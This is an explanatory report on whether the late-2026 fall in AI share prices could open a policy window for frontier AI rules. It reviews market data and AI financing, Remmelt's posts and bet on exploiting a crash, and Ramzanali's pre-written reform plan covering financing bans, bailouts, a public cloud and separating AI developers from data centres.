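# An AI market correction as a window for frontier AI governance

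## What an AI market correction is, and which rules are at stake

A market correction is a fall of more than 10% in a share index from its recent high. An AI market correction is one led by shares in companies that develop artificial intelligence, make its chips or run its data centres. It matters for policy because binding rules for frontier AI are in dispute. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a handful of companies build. The rules, here called frontier AI governance, target severe risks through mandatory testing, audits, incident reports, licences or limits on training. Some supporters of such rules expect a collapse in AI investment to be their best opportunity, because progress would slow, the companies would lose political influence, and legislators would want to act. Others expect a collapse to discredit warnings about advanced AI, or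 to end with governments rescuing the industry and loosening the rules on it.

The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy US index, set a record close on 6 October 2026. The Nasdaq-100, a narrower index of large companies on the same exchange, fell into a correction on 2 November, according to a Bloomberg report in Econbrowser's *Nasdaq Correction* (2026). The Composite did the same on 5 November, when it fell 5.5% to 24,315. The Straits Times' *Nasdaq posts biggest daily drop in 19 months* (2026) put that day's loss across the S&P 500, the broad index of large US companies, at $3 trillion. On 20 November the S&P 500 and the Dow Jones Industrial Average passed the 10% decline that marks a correction, as CBS News' *Stocks enter correction territory, driven by a deepening tech rout* (2026) reported, and the Composite closed at 22,618, about 18% below its record. Prices had partly recovered by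 3 December, when the Composite closed at 24,773, still about 10% below its record, and the S&P 500 closed at 7,406, according to CNA's *Wall Street ends mixed after US senators grill Nvidia CEO*. Chip shares and Asian markets fell much further. A 27 November note by the Indian brokerage JM Financial, reported by NDTV Profit (2026), found that South Korea's Kospi had fallen 48.5% from its 2026 peak, the main US chip index 40.1%, Taiwan's Taiex 23.3% and Japan's Nikkei 21.7%.

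Corrections are fairly common. The Nasdaq was in one in March 2026, which RTHK's *Nasdaq in correction as Wall Street slumps over war* (2026) attributed to the US-Israeli war on Iran, and November's was the third of the year, according to finanzen.at's *Nasdaq Stock Market Correction* (2026). Chris Larkin of the broker E*TRADE told CBS News that only five of the 15 corrections since 1983 had become bear markets, which are falls of 20% or more. The Nasdaq-100 was down 20% at one point during trading on 25 November and closed about 17% down, according to The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026).

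Investors had several reasons to sell. Amazon and Alphabet missed earnings estimates, US inflation of 3.8% made higher interest rates likely, and the chief executive of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, was caught up in a scandal. But on 5 November The Straits Times listed first the fear that AI regulation would tighten because Democrats had won control of Congress two days earlier. Some investors sold because they already expected new rules, which complicates the usual argument that a crash leads to rules. If new laws follow, part of the demand for them will have existed before prices fell.

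### Correction, bust and economy-wide crash

The word "crash" covers events that would affect voters and legislators differently. A share-price correction reduces shareholders' paper wealth and may leave everything else in place. This was roughly the situation in the United States in early December 2026. JM Financial's analysts found that earnings had held up (Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled to $115.8 billion), and they still projected higher spending by the big cloud companies in 2027. The one sign of strain they saw in funding was that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had raised a smaller round in November, on worse terms. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, floated its shares at $83 in the week that ended with the sell-off of 20 November. The shares fell below that price the following week but stood at $110.76 on 1 December, as The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher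 as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) reported. A correction like this gives legislators a talking point that a rally can remove within weeks, and it doesn't by itself cut research budgets or close lobbying offices.

A bust is a sustained drop in the money that goes into AI companies and data centres. Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, describes how one would unfold. Lenders charge the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest data centres, more for credit. The hyperscalers stop building, dismiss staff and pause research that doesn't yet earn money. Construction firms and "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out computing power, lose their main customers, and some of them fail. He bases this on the dot-com bust, in which the Nasdaq lost 80% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, Silicon Valley lost 200,000 jobs and about 4,800 internet companies disappeared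 by mid-2003. A bust would affect things that supporters of frontier rules care about, because it would reduce budgets for both research and politics. But it would mainly hurt employees, shareholders and savers, whose grievance would be lost money and perhaps fraud. A legislature can address that grievance without regulating dangerous models.

In an economy-wide crash, losses spread through credit, banks and household wealth and cause a general recession. Ramzanali's reference point is 2008, when 10 million Americans lost their homes, nearly 9 million lost their jobs and household wealth fell by 26% from its peak. Demand for government action would be strongest in such a crash, and legislators would pass the most laws. But most of that demand would concern jobs, mortgages and banks, so there would also be the most competition for legislators' time. Governments would also have their strongest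 motive to rescue companies, including AI companies.

These categories overlap at the edges. The dot-com bust continued into a US recession that began in March 2001, so trouble in one sector can bring a wider downturn without a banking crisis. Strategists also disagreed in early December about where the 2026 fall was heading. NDTV Profit's *S&P 500 Muted As Nvidia's Huang Triggers Rotation Out Of Tech* reported both JPMorgan's forecast of 8,200 for the S&P 500 in 2027 and a downgrade of US shares by Kepler, whose strategists expect technology stocks to end 2027 lower.

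### How companies pay for the building

Whether a correction turns into something worse depends largely on where the money comes from. Most of it goes on capital spending on long-lived assets, mainly data centres and their chips. JM Financial put this spending at about $730 billion in 2026 for the four largest US cloud companies. Ramzanali cites J.P. Morgan analysts who expect $5 trillion of AI infrastructure investment over five years and think the industry would need $650 billion of revenue a year to justify it; consultants at Bain put the necessary figure at $2 trillion. He compares these figures with 2025 revenues of $13 billion at OpenAI and $4 billion at Anthropic. But Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a source, that Anthropic's revenue had passed an annual rate of $65 billion by the end of July. The gap between actual and necessary revenue is still wide, but much narrower than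 it looked in the spring.

The hyperscalers can pay for much of their capital spending out of their own profits, but in the September quarter that spending exceeded cash from operations at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, according to JM Financial. A company in that position has to draw down savings, sell shares or borrow. On 1 December Amazon said it was seeking $13 billion through notes that holders can convert into shares.

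Much of the borrowing is harder to trace than an ordinary corporate bond. Some companies set up a special-purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity that borrows to build a data centre and holds the debt itself. Others rent capacity from neoclouds, which carry heavy debts of their own. Private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system, supply part of the money. Ramzanali points out that "private" is misleading, because these funds invest on behalf of pension schemes, life insurers and retirement accounts.

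Suppliers also invest in their customers, a practice that critics call circular financing. A chipmaker buys a stake in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker books a sale, and its share price benefits. JM Financial found that Nvidia's stakes in private companies rose to $47.9 billion within a year. Nvidia has also guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's data-centre leases.

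A loss of confidence could spread through these links. Suppose outside investors decline to fund a developer's next round. The developer cancels orders and falls behind on rent. Its chip supplier loses the sale, writes down its stake and, if it has guaranteed the lease, owes the rent too. The landlord's lenders mark down their loans, and the funds behind them lend less to businesses unrelated to AI. Falling share prices would also reduce household spending. Ramzanali says the seven largest technology companies make up 35% of the US stock market and cites an estimate that a fall on the dot-com scale would wipe out over $20 trillion of household wealth.

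There is reason to doubt that it would go so far. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, note that the AI boom has not involved the broad household borrowing that made the housing bubble so destructive. They also resist treating AI as one bubble. In the standard model they use, an asset's price is P = F + B. F is the discounted value of the cash that investors can reasonably expect from the asset. B is the bubble, which buyers pay for only because they expect to sell to somebody else later. In the simplest version, B has to keep growing at investors' required rate of return for as long as it lasts, so it can't level off.

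Nobody observes F directly, so a fall in price can mean that a bubble has shrunk or that investors have changed their minds about future profits. Wang and Chen found the most bubble-like pricing in private AI developers, thinly profitable application companies and speculative data-centre projects, and the best-supported prices among the large listed suppliers of infrastructure. Yet chip shares fell hardest in November, while analysts were still raising their earnings forecasts. A plausible explanation is that chipmakers' revenue, though solid, comes from their customers' capital spending, and so depends on the confidence of whoever funds those customers.

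### The policy window and its three premises

The hope that a crash would help a law pass draws on a well-known model of lawmaking. The political scientist John Kingdon set it out in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with people who worked on federal health and transport policy. He describes three streams that run through government largely independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition they had tolerated as something government should fix, often after a disaster or an alarming statistic. In the proposal stream, specialists draft and revise solutions, sometimes for years before anybody in power wants one. In the politics stream, the public mood shifts, elections replace officeholders, and organised interests gain or lose strength.

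A policy window opens when a change in problems or politics lets an advocate connect a problem, a proposed policy and political support. It tends to close quickly because attention moves on, officials believe they have dealt with the matter, or sympathetic officials leave office. An advocate who starts drafting after the window opens is usually too late.

A crash can stir the problem and politics streams, but it can't draft a bill. It also puts a particular problem in front of legislators, namely financial loss. The severe risks of frontier AI, such as help with cyberattacks or the loss of human control over AI systems, are a separate problem, and somebody has to persuade legislators that the two belong together. With that in mind, the case for a crash as an opportunity comes down to three premises that evidence can test:

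1. A bust lengthens timelines, the estimates of how long AI will take to reach a stated level of capability. Less money would buy less effective compute, which is the computing power used for training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. The premise fails if companies protect their training runs and cut elsewhere, or if governments make up the shortfall.
2. A bust weakens lobbying. This belongs to the politics stream. It fails if poorer companies go on spending on politics, or if legislators listen more closely to an industry that is laying off workers.
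3. A bust creates appetite for rules. It isn't enough here to show that crashes produce laws of some kind. The appetite has to extend to frontier AI, and past the accounting and lending practices that caused the losses.

The first premise falls somewhat outside Kingdon's model. Longer timelines give legislators more time to pass a bill before the systems they worry about exist, but they don't help the bill pass. They may even hurt its chances, since legislators can more easily put off acting on a more distant danger. The premises also require downturns of different severity. A correction might produce some appetite for rules without affecting research or lobbying, but the first two premises require an actual bust.

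### The rules in force when prices began to fall

The European Union had the most developed rules in October 2026. Its AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce severe risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has had the power to fine providers since August 2026.

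In the United States, the binding rules came from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and protects employees who raise concerns. New York had enacted the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois also had a frontier AI law. The California and New York laws rely mainly on disclosure, and neither requires developers to get a licence before training or releasing a model.

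On 29 September 2026, a week before the Nasdaq's record, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, signed a White House accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety. The accord has no legal force, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". No federal statute required developers to test a frontier model before release, submit to an audit or report an incident, although OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules earlier that month.

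The state laws gave Congress text it could copy, so Kingdon's proposal stream already held substantial material. Those laws were also vulnerable to preemption, in which a federal law bars states from making or enforcing their own rules on a subject. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop one such ban from a budget bill, but that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A federal bill passed during a policy window could therefore build on the state laws or override them.

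## The argument that a crash would let campaigners restrict AI companies

Campaigners who want to restrain frontier AI can use copyright, labour, environmental and liability law without waiting for a frontier AI bill, and campaigners in those fields have their own reasons to use these laws against AI companies. A series of forum posts builds on this to argue for exploiting a crash. The posts are signed Remmelt, whose account on LessWrong, a site where AI safety researchers debate, is under the name Remmelt Ellen. He has raised money for AI Safety Camp, a research training programme, and still posts on the forum of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds AI safety work, though he says he has left the movement.

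Remmelt (2024) first posed the idea to readers as a question on 19 August 2024, in *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*. He turned it into an argument that October, and in April 2025 he added two posts on how to prepare. *Preparing for an AI Market Crash* (Remmelt, 2025) collects the three later posts in a sequence.

### From lost funding to enforceable rules

In August 2024, Remmelt imagined a brief bust in which investment drops massively, the public sours on generative AI, and politicians stop listening to AI executives, partly because AI money no longer backs the politicians' campaigns. In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, Remmelt (2025) predicts that executives who are distracted and short of money will struggle to fight off coordinated campaigns. He expects journalists who once flattered the companies to attack them, and the public to be angry about the wasted money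 as well as the harm. He thinks a coalition that is ready to act can then win restrictions that the companies would normally block. The opportunity would be short, in his view, because this would be the last big crash before the leading developers break even. Once they earn billions, he expects restricting them to be close to impossible.

The coalition would include safety advocates, artists, exploited workers, whistleblowers, environmentalists and experts on deepfakes and disinformation. Most members wouldn't need to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. Remmelt names four measures they could agree on: limits on computing power, limits on data scraping (the bulk copying of online text and images for training), worker protections and product liability. He also wants authorities to enforce existing laws, which could start without a legislative vote.

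These rules could restrain frontier development even if legislators passed them for other reasons. Artists object to scraping because developers use their work without paying. But frontier developers train on vast amounts of scraped material, so a duty to get permission would raise the cost of every large model. Remmelt (2024), in *Remmelt's Quick takes*, recommended donating to the European Guild for AI Regulation and the Concept Art Association to fund lobbying in the EU against "the data scraping that makes large models possible". Product liability would give a developer a reason to test a model longer or sell it for fewer purposes. Worker protections could reduce the savings employers expect from automation, and so reduce the sales that fund the next model. A cap on computing power would limit training directly, and environmentalists might support one because data centres use electricity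 and water.

In a reply under his first post, Remmelt also suggested premarket approval. A developer would have to design a model around uses specified in advance, and independent auditors would vet its safety tests. A general-purpose model would have trouble qualifying because it has no short list of uses. Remmelt hopes to make such models hard to develop commercially.

These measures might not all restrict frontier AI development. A rich developer can buy licences for its data, and a scraping ban would leave existing models in place. Liability mostly concerns products that reach customers, so a company could still train a dangerous model and use it internally. A developer could install different cooling to meet a limit on water use and keep running the same chips. Of the four measures, only the compute cap targets training itself, and it is probably the one that people concerned about wages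 or copyright would be least willing to support. The coalition could create public pressure for a law, but unless safety advocates influence the drafting, the law might do little about the risks they care about.

### The cost to rules on AGI

Remmelt concedes that a crash would make it harder to pass rules against the specific risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He expects these rules to lose support because the public would doubt that AGI is possible at all. In April 2025 he predicted that, at the bottom of the slump, people would ridicule warnings about powerful AI. He accepts this loss of support because he thinks enough people would want to restrict the companies for other reasons.

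This is a bigger concession than he suggests. Mandatory tests for dangerous capabilities, reports of safety incidents and licences for training all depend on legislators taking severe risks seriously. Even if Remmelt's coalition won all four items on his list, there might still be no auditor inside a frontier company and no agency that learned of near misses.

He also thinks the AI safety community is badly placed to lead such a campaign. Its members mostly chose to advise companies and governments from inside, and he argues that this approach was already failing by 2025. OpenAI had closed its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people, and the US government was dismantling its AI Safety Institute. In his view, the community is insular, has few people who can broker agreements between groups that often oppose each other, and lacks training in civil disobedience.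 In the last post in the sequence, he therefore asks donors to fund outside groups before a crash, including voice actors, tech workers, investigators and Christian campaigners. He wants the money given without conditions because some of these groups distrust people who have been close to the AI companies.

PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause on frontier development, accepts part of this argument. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement must be organised before a window opens. But they want it to stay focused on catastrophic risk and a pause, and they refuse to associate it with general anti-AI sentiment because they worry that a broader movement would drift from its purpose or attract violent factions. If Remmelt is right about public ridicule, though, PauseAI's message would suffer most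 in a crash.

PauseAI has nonetheless marched with people who have other motives. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* describes a protest in London in early 2026, organised with a new group called Pull the Plug, where speakers covered extinction, corporate power and other harms. Illustrators complained about scraping, and many marchers complained about data centres. Attendance peaked at about 300, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. The march shows that these groups can protest together, but agreeing on a bill would be much harder. Transformer judged that the organisers' next test would be holding the coalition together.

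### Is it worth preparing for an unlikely crash?

Remmelt argues that his readers should prepare for a crash even if they think one is highly unlikely, because so much could be won afterwards. The only comparable opportunity he can think of is a "warning shot", an accident in which an AI system causes or nearly causes a catastrophe. He would rather not depend on one, because nobody knows when or how it would come, and a convincing one would mean that AI was already very powerful. Even then, the industry might keep its backers by promising safer versions. He also doubts that governments would respond rationally, and points out that research on making viruses more dangerous continued after people had linked it to a possible catastrophe.

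Suppose campaigners spend *C* preparing for a crash that has probability *p*. If the crash comes, their preparation raises the chance of winning a useful law by *d*, and that law is worth *V* in money. Preparing is worth the cost if *p* × *d* × *V* is greater than *C*, so *V* must be greater than *C* / (*p* × *d*). The table shows this break-even value when *C* is $600,000, which is slightly more than da Rui and Fournes say PauseAI spent in three years.

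| Probability of a crash (*p*) | *d* = 0.1 percentage points | *d* = 1 point | *d* = 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $15 billion | $1.5 billion | $150 million |
| 40% | $1.5 billion | $150 million | $15 million |
| 80% | $750 million | $75 million | $7.5 million |

Suppose an AI catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage and the law would cut its probability by 0.1 percentage points. The law would then be worth $10 billion, and preparation would be worth its cost in every cell except the top left. If preparation cost ten times as much, every figure in the table would rise tenfold, and preparation would not be worth its cost in two more cells. On these assumptions, Remmelt is right that a low probability of a crash doesn't settle whether to prepare.

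But the calculation also shows that people have been arguing about the probability of a crash when they should have been arguing about the effect of preparation, which is more uncertain. Estimates of that effect differ by a factor of 100, compared with 20 for the crash probabilities in the table, and there is no good evidence on its actual size. It could even be negative, for example if a campaign against the whole industry made legislators less willing to hear about severe risks.

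A law worth $10 billion would also justify many other uses of the same money. Preparation that helps only after a crash has to do more good than campaigning that helps at any time. With a 4% chance of a crash and a gain of 10 points if one happens, preparation adds 0.4 points overall, so ordinary campaigning that adds half a point would be a better use of the money. Most of what Remmelt proposes, such as training organisers and building alliances, would be useful without a crash too. That makes it a safer investment, but it also makes the possibility of a crash less of a reason to fund it.

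The value of the law may also depend on why the crash happened. Remmelt expected one partly because he thought models had stopped improving much. If they had, the danger would be further away, and a law passed in the slump would have to stay in force until the danger returned. He does think it would return, since in August 2024 he allowed 20 years for companies to develop robots and automation that could put society on a path to extinction.

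### How his forecasts moved

Remmelt defined a crash as a large reduction in AI investment and a crash in AI shares, both lasting at least three months. All his estimates under the August 2024 post cover the five years to August 2029.

| Date | Probability | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2024 | 80% or more | High spending, little revenue and no profit at the main developers |
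| 10 October 2024 | 90% or more | None stated |
| 11 November 2024 | 80% | The new administration's ties to tech investors |
| 12 February 2025 | 40% | Tech leaders gained influence over the US government faster than he expected |
| 27 February 2025 | 50% | Microsoft cancelled data-centre deals, and cheap rivals such as DeepSeek competed with loss-making developers |
| 8 March 2025 | 60% | Disappointing progress at OpenAI and a possible recession |
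| 17 March 2025 | 70% | Two hours spent compiling the factors on each side |

After the 2024 US election he also edited the October post to say that he now thought a crash less likely, because the new administration seemed set to race for AI whether or not anybody needed it. In March 2025 he said his November estimate should have been 70%. His estimate fell from 90% to 40% and then rose to 70% in about five months, so it is best read as one person's changing impression. The fall in shares since October 2026 had not met his definition of a crash by early December. It was less than three months old, and analysts still expected the big cloud companies to spend more in 2027.

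In *Who wants to bet me $25k at 1:7 odds*, Remmelt (2025) offered on 8 April to pay $3,125 if there was no AI market crash within a year, in return for $25,000 if there was one. He would break even if the probability of a crash was about 11% (he put the break-even point at 12.5%), although he had guessed a 40% chance of a crash that year. When a reader, NunoSempere, asked why he offered such poor odds, he said he wanted to make a profit. He planned to give any winnings to organisers who could act quickly against AI companies weakened by the crash.

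Marcus Abramovitch, an experienced trader, agreed to a modified version. In the terms set out by Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025), in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt would pay $5,000 if there was no crash by the end of 2026 and receive $25,000 if there was. A crash meant that at least two of three things had happened:

- OpenAI's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $1.6 billion.
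- Anthropic's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue was below $8.5 billion in any quarter to the end of 2026.

Remmelt put his chance of winning at about a quarter, which would have made the bet worth $2,500 to him on average. Eleven days later he cut it to one in eight, which meant an expected loss of $1,250. Abramovitch's estimate was 4%. In early 2026 a LessWrong user, Lee Bousfield, pointed out that Remmelt could no longer win. OpenAI had reportedly taken in $13.1 billion in 2025, Anthropic had also passed its thresholds, and Nvidia could not trigger a crash alone. Abramovitch agreed and asked for payment.

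The lost bet is evidence against Remmelt's picture of companies losing customers to cheap rivals, but much weaker evidence against his forecast of a bust. He had said from the start that the crash would more plausibly come from investors while subscriptions held up. He had asked for criteria based on investment, but the two men couldn't agree on a clean measure. Abramovitch worried that interest rates, tariffs or one large funding round could distort the result.

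### Objections from readers

Several readers doubted that a crash would weaken the companies enough. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Karthik Tadepalli told Remmelt that the US government would probably prop them up, especially given competition from China. Remmelt disagreed, but said he might change his mind if military contracts grew quickly or if support approached the scale of the $280 billion CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises US chipmaking. On LessWrong, Mitchell Porter noted that Google has plenty of its own money and that other developers have rich patrons. A crash could therefore remove some developers but leave the companies with the most lobbying power.

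Another commenter, Knight Lee, expected larger companies to buy the failed ones and people to go on using AI much as before. He thought only investors, who are used to losing bets, would be outraged. Remmelt replied that the industry depends on stories about future profits, so one prominent failure could make investors abandon the rest. He added that artists, privacy advocates and families targeted by deepfakes were already angry. Knight Lee then put the chance of a cascading crash at 25%. Remmelt's point about existing anger is the stronger of his two, but it also suggests that these groups may not need a crash. PauseAI volunteers were among those who contacted senators before the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI rules in July 2025, during the boom.

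Remmelt conceded more to Vladimir Nesov, who argued that AI companies can cut research spending quickly, while the owners of data centres can't recover what they spent on building them. Nesov said a glut would make computing power cheap and might leave the developers no worse off. Remmelt called this a solid point that he had forgotten. He worried that researchers freed from commercial pressure would use the cheap chips to invent more efficient kinds of model, and he concluded that a crash by itself wouldn't be enough to deter the companies.

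A crash could also hurt the campaigners. Remmelt acknowledged in the discussion of his first bet offer that a general market crash would make it harder to fund organisers. He had asked people with well-paid tech jobs to donate, and a bust would put some of those jobs at risk. PauseAI's reserves were thin, and da Rui and Fournes expected them to run out in October 2026, the month AI shares began to fall.

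In the most popular comment on the LessWrong version of the April 2025 post, Seth Herd complained that Remmelt never explained how anybody should use the moment. Remmelt replied that organisers who had led one of the largest grassroots movements in recent history were refining a plan, and told readers to check back in a month. About seven months later, the sequence still contained the same three posts and no such plan. The posts name groups to fund and types of rule to demand, but contain no draft law or order of priorities, so in Kingdon's terms they describe the politics stream in some detail but add little to the proposal stream.

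## Reform plans written in advance of a crash

Scholars and campaigners who study corporate power have written the kind of legislative plan that Remmelt's posts lack. The most complete plan is *After the AI Crash*, which Ramzanali published in March 2026. He directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university group that develops policy proposals.

He wrote it early because he thought Congress had put together the Dodd-Frank Act, its main financial reform after the 2008 crisis, too quickly to debate larger changes to the industry's structure. He told Hendrix (2026), in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, that people reacting to a crisis don't have the imaginative capacity for big ideas. MacCarthy (2025) had made a similar call in *Policymakers Have to Prepare Now for When the AI Bubble Bursts*, four months before the paper came out.

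Ramzanali doesn't claim that a crash is certain. He would rather Congress passed the laws he proposes before one, since they might prevent it, but he thinks the political will would come from a crisis. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June, Sarah Myers West (2026) of the AI Now Institute warned that concentrated risk in the industry could do great damage whether or not the bubble bursts.

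A plan written in advance may not fit the crash that happens. Ramzanali allows for this by making some proposals conditional. For example, he would have Congress ban suppliers from investing in their customers if those investments turned out to be a direct cause of the crash. This is a sensible precaution, but establishing the cause would take time, and the policy window might close first.

### The eight groups of proposals

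1. Curb risky financing. Congress would ban circular equity financing, require disclosure of data-centre debt, and stop states and cities from subsidising data centres.
2. Prosecute any fraud under existing criminal law and seek prison sentences.
3. Buy failed companies' data centres and run them as a public cloud.
4. Fund AI research for public purposes, such as medicine and weather forecasting, which companies might drop in a slump.
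5. Protect workers. Congress would expand unemployment insurance and remove work requirements from welfare programmes. It would also limit surveillance at work and create a "Digital Works Progress Administration", modelled on a New Deal programme, to give laid-off software developers and designers government jobs.
6. Separate companies that develop AI from companies that own data centres and chips.
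7. Regulate chips, cloud computing and AI models like utilities, and create a digital regulator.
8. Ban advertising, prices and wages based on tracking individuals.

These groups contain 14 measures. Four concern finance, three workers, three competition, and the remaining four public computing, research funding and commercial surveillance. None would require a developer to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. Ramzanali explicitly restricts the paper to crises of over-investment, and he lists terrorism using AI-enabled biological design tools among the other crises that need separate plans.

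### Banning suppliers from investing in their customers

The ban on circular equity financing would affect frontier developers most quickly, because their suppliers are among their largest investors. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and most of the neoclouds, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft have invested in Anthropic. Suppliers have long lent money to customers. In the dot-com boom, the equipment makers Lucent, Nortel and Cisco financed over $10 billion of their customers' purchases. But Ramzanali considers it new for suppliers to buy shares on a large scale in customers that have never made a profit.

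He objects that these deals make a supplier's own money look like independent demand, which draws in other investors. Sharma (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, adds that the deals can also raise reported profits, because accounting rules let an investor count a rise in the value of its stake as income even if it hasn't sold any shares. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026, and Alphabet reported about $28.7 billion in similar gains.

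Under a ban, chip and cloud companies would pay these profits out to their own shareholders. Ramzanali expects many shareholders to put the money back into AI, but through diversified portfolios, so that one failure would be less likely to bring down the rest. Developers would have to raise money from investors who don't profit from their orders. They would probably raise less or pay more for it, which could slow the training of larger models. But a developer short of money might also cut its safety research.

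Sharma thinks enforcers could break up these holdings under existing antitrust law, which would avoid waiting for a crash or a new statute. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, published a staff report in January 2025 that he treats as a guide to bringing the cases. But antitrust cases can take years, and courts may disagree with the enforcers. Ramzanali gives similar reasons for preferring outright bans on surveillance business models.

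A more serious objection is that shareholdings may be the wrong target. Social Europe's *After the AI Bubble Bursts* argues that banks and insurers have little exposure to AI shares, and that the danger is in private credit, because borrowers will default if data centres earn too little.

Ramzanali also proposes banning large debt deals that hide the true source of the money, stopping public companies from shifting debt out of their financial disclosures, and requiring public disclosure of all data-centre financing. Technology companies have moved at least $120 billion off their books through special-purpose vehicles, including $27 billion for a Meta data centre in Louisiana. Americans for Financial Reform's *AFR Endorses the AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026) backs a bill that would give policymakers details of private AI financing. But these are mostly disclosure rules, and a pension fund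 could read every document and still lend too much, so the reply only partly answers the objection.

### Ruling out a bailout in advance

Ramzanali opposes rescuing AI companies or the financial firms behind them. If the government gave relief anyway, he would want something in return, such as shares in the companies. Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, and Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund went further in a joint report on 21 October 2026. According to Common Dreams' *'Working People Will Pay a High Price'*, they say the government should not "under any circumstances" give support that would keep a failing AI company in business. Under their plan, courts would liquidate failed companies in an orderly way, and federal aid would go to workers, households and communities.

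Liquidating a frontier AI developer would raise a safety problem because its trained models are among its most valuable assets, and creditors want them sold for the best price. A frontier AI law would need to specify who may buy the models and what security the buyer must have.

House progressives have drafted a resolution along similar lines. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, led the work. The American Prospect obtained the seven-page draft and reported on it on 28 October. The sponsors had not yet introduced it, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*. Casar wanted a vote early in the next Congress if Democrats won control, or sooner. Democrats won in November, and the new Congress meets in January 2027.

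The resolution is non-binding, though it would put members on record. It calls on Congress to refuse both extra funds and "exceptional regulatory support" to companies facing insolvency or collapse because of trouble in the AI market. Including regulatory support matters for frontier rules because a government can help a company by exempting it from regulation as well as by paying it. But the resolution would not cover a profitable company such as Google, which could still ask for looser rules on the grounds that the industry as a whole was in trouble.

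Ramzanali also told Hendrix he worries that tax breaks and overpriced government contracts could amount to a "slow bailout". About forty states already subsidise data centres. In Missouri, a project that creates 10 jobs and invests $25 million can avoid all state and local sales taxes. He also notes that J.P. Morgan's analysts estimated that capital markets would fall $1.4 trillion short of funding AI infrastructure, and labelled the gap a need for "Alternative Capital/Government". He would end the state and city subsidies and have Congress openly debate any national support.

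The case for a rescue is that the economy now depends on AI investment. Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, who wrote in late 2025 that such investment made up half of economic growth and that a reversal would risk recession. Matthew Scherer, who wrote that report and co-wrote the October one, replies that the failure of technology companies would spread less than the failure of banks. Ramzanali partly agrees, because OpenAI has no depositors who could start a run. But losses can spread in other ways, and both warn elsewhere about debts that link AI companies to pension funds and insurers. Those warnings support tighter financial rules, but they also give a future government a reason to rescue the companies.

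### A public cloud from failed data centres

If neoclouds and data centre owners fail, courts may sell their buildings and chips at a heavy discount. Ramzanali wants governments to buy some of them and offer computing power to researchers as a public service. The National Science Foundation already runs a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time on a mix of commercial and publicly supported machines. Critics of the original plan for the resource said paying for commercial cloud services would strengthen the large cloud companies. Under Ramzanali's proposal, Congress would let the national laboratories and state computing centres buy failed data centres and run them directly.

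A public purchase of a data centre could turn into a bailout of its lenders. If several public bodies bid for the same site, they would push up the price and the lenders would recover more. Ramzanali warns public buyers about this, and they could protect themselves by agreeing a maximum price. They would also have to judge how long the chips will stay useful, which investors already dispute. A cheap data centre could be a poor purchase if it needs new chips within a few years.

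A public cloud could either raise or lower frontier risk. It might let academic safety researchers run large experiments that they often can't afford. But it would also bring computing power left idle by a bust back into use, offsetting part of the slowdown that some supporters of frontier rules hope for. The effect would depend largely on who gets access and whether the operator limits large training runs.

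### Separating AI models from data centres

Ramzanali's most drastic proposal is modeled on the Glass-Steagall Act, four sections of a 1933 law that separated commercial banks, which take deposits, from investment banks. The law forced J.P. Morgan to split, which created Morgan Stanley. Congress repealed the separation in 1999.

In the AI version, a company that develops AI models, or software that uses them, could not own data centres, chip factories or power generation. It also could not own the businesses that such infrastructure needs, including cloud computing and chip design. It could still rent computing power under an ordinary contract. Ramzanali gives examples of the results:

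- Nvidia would sell its stakes in dozens of AI model and application companies.
- OpenAI would leave its data-centre joint ventures, such as Stargate, and sell its stakes in the chipmaker AMD and the neocloud CoreWeave.
- Alphabet would probably keep its software and sell Google Cloud and its chip, energy and data-centre businesses.
- Amazon would separate its cloud business from its shop, and the cloud business would give up its shares in Anthropic and OpenAI.
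- Microsoft would spin off Azure, its cloud business.
- SpaceX would undo its merger with xAI or give up its plans for data centres in space.

He expects this to restrain spending. A company like Google can now use its search profits to pay for chips, data centres and models without convincing outsiders that each makes sense. An independent cloud company would have less reason to subsidise a developer, and a developer would have to justify its orders to more investors.

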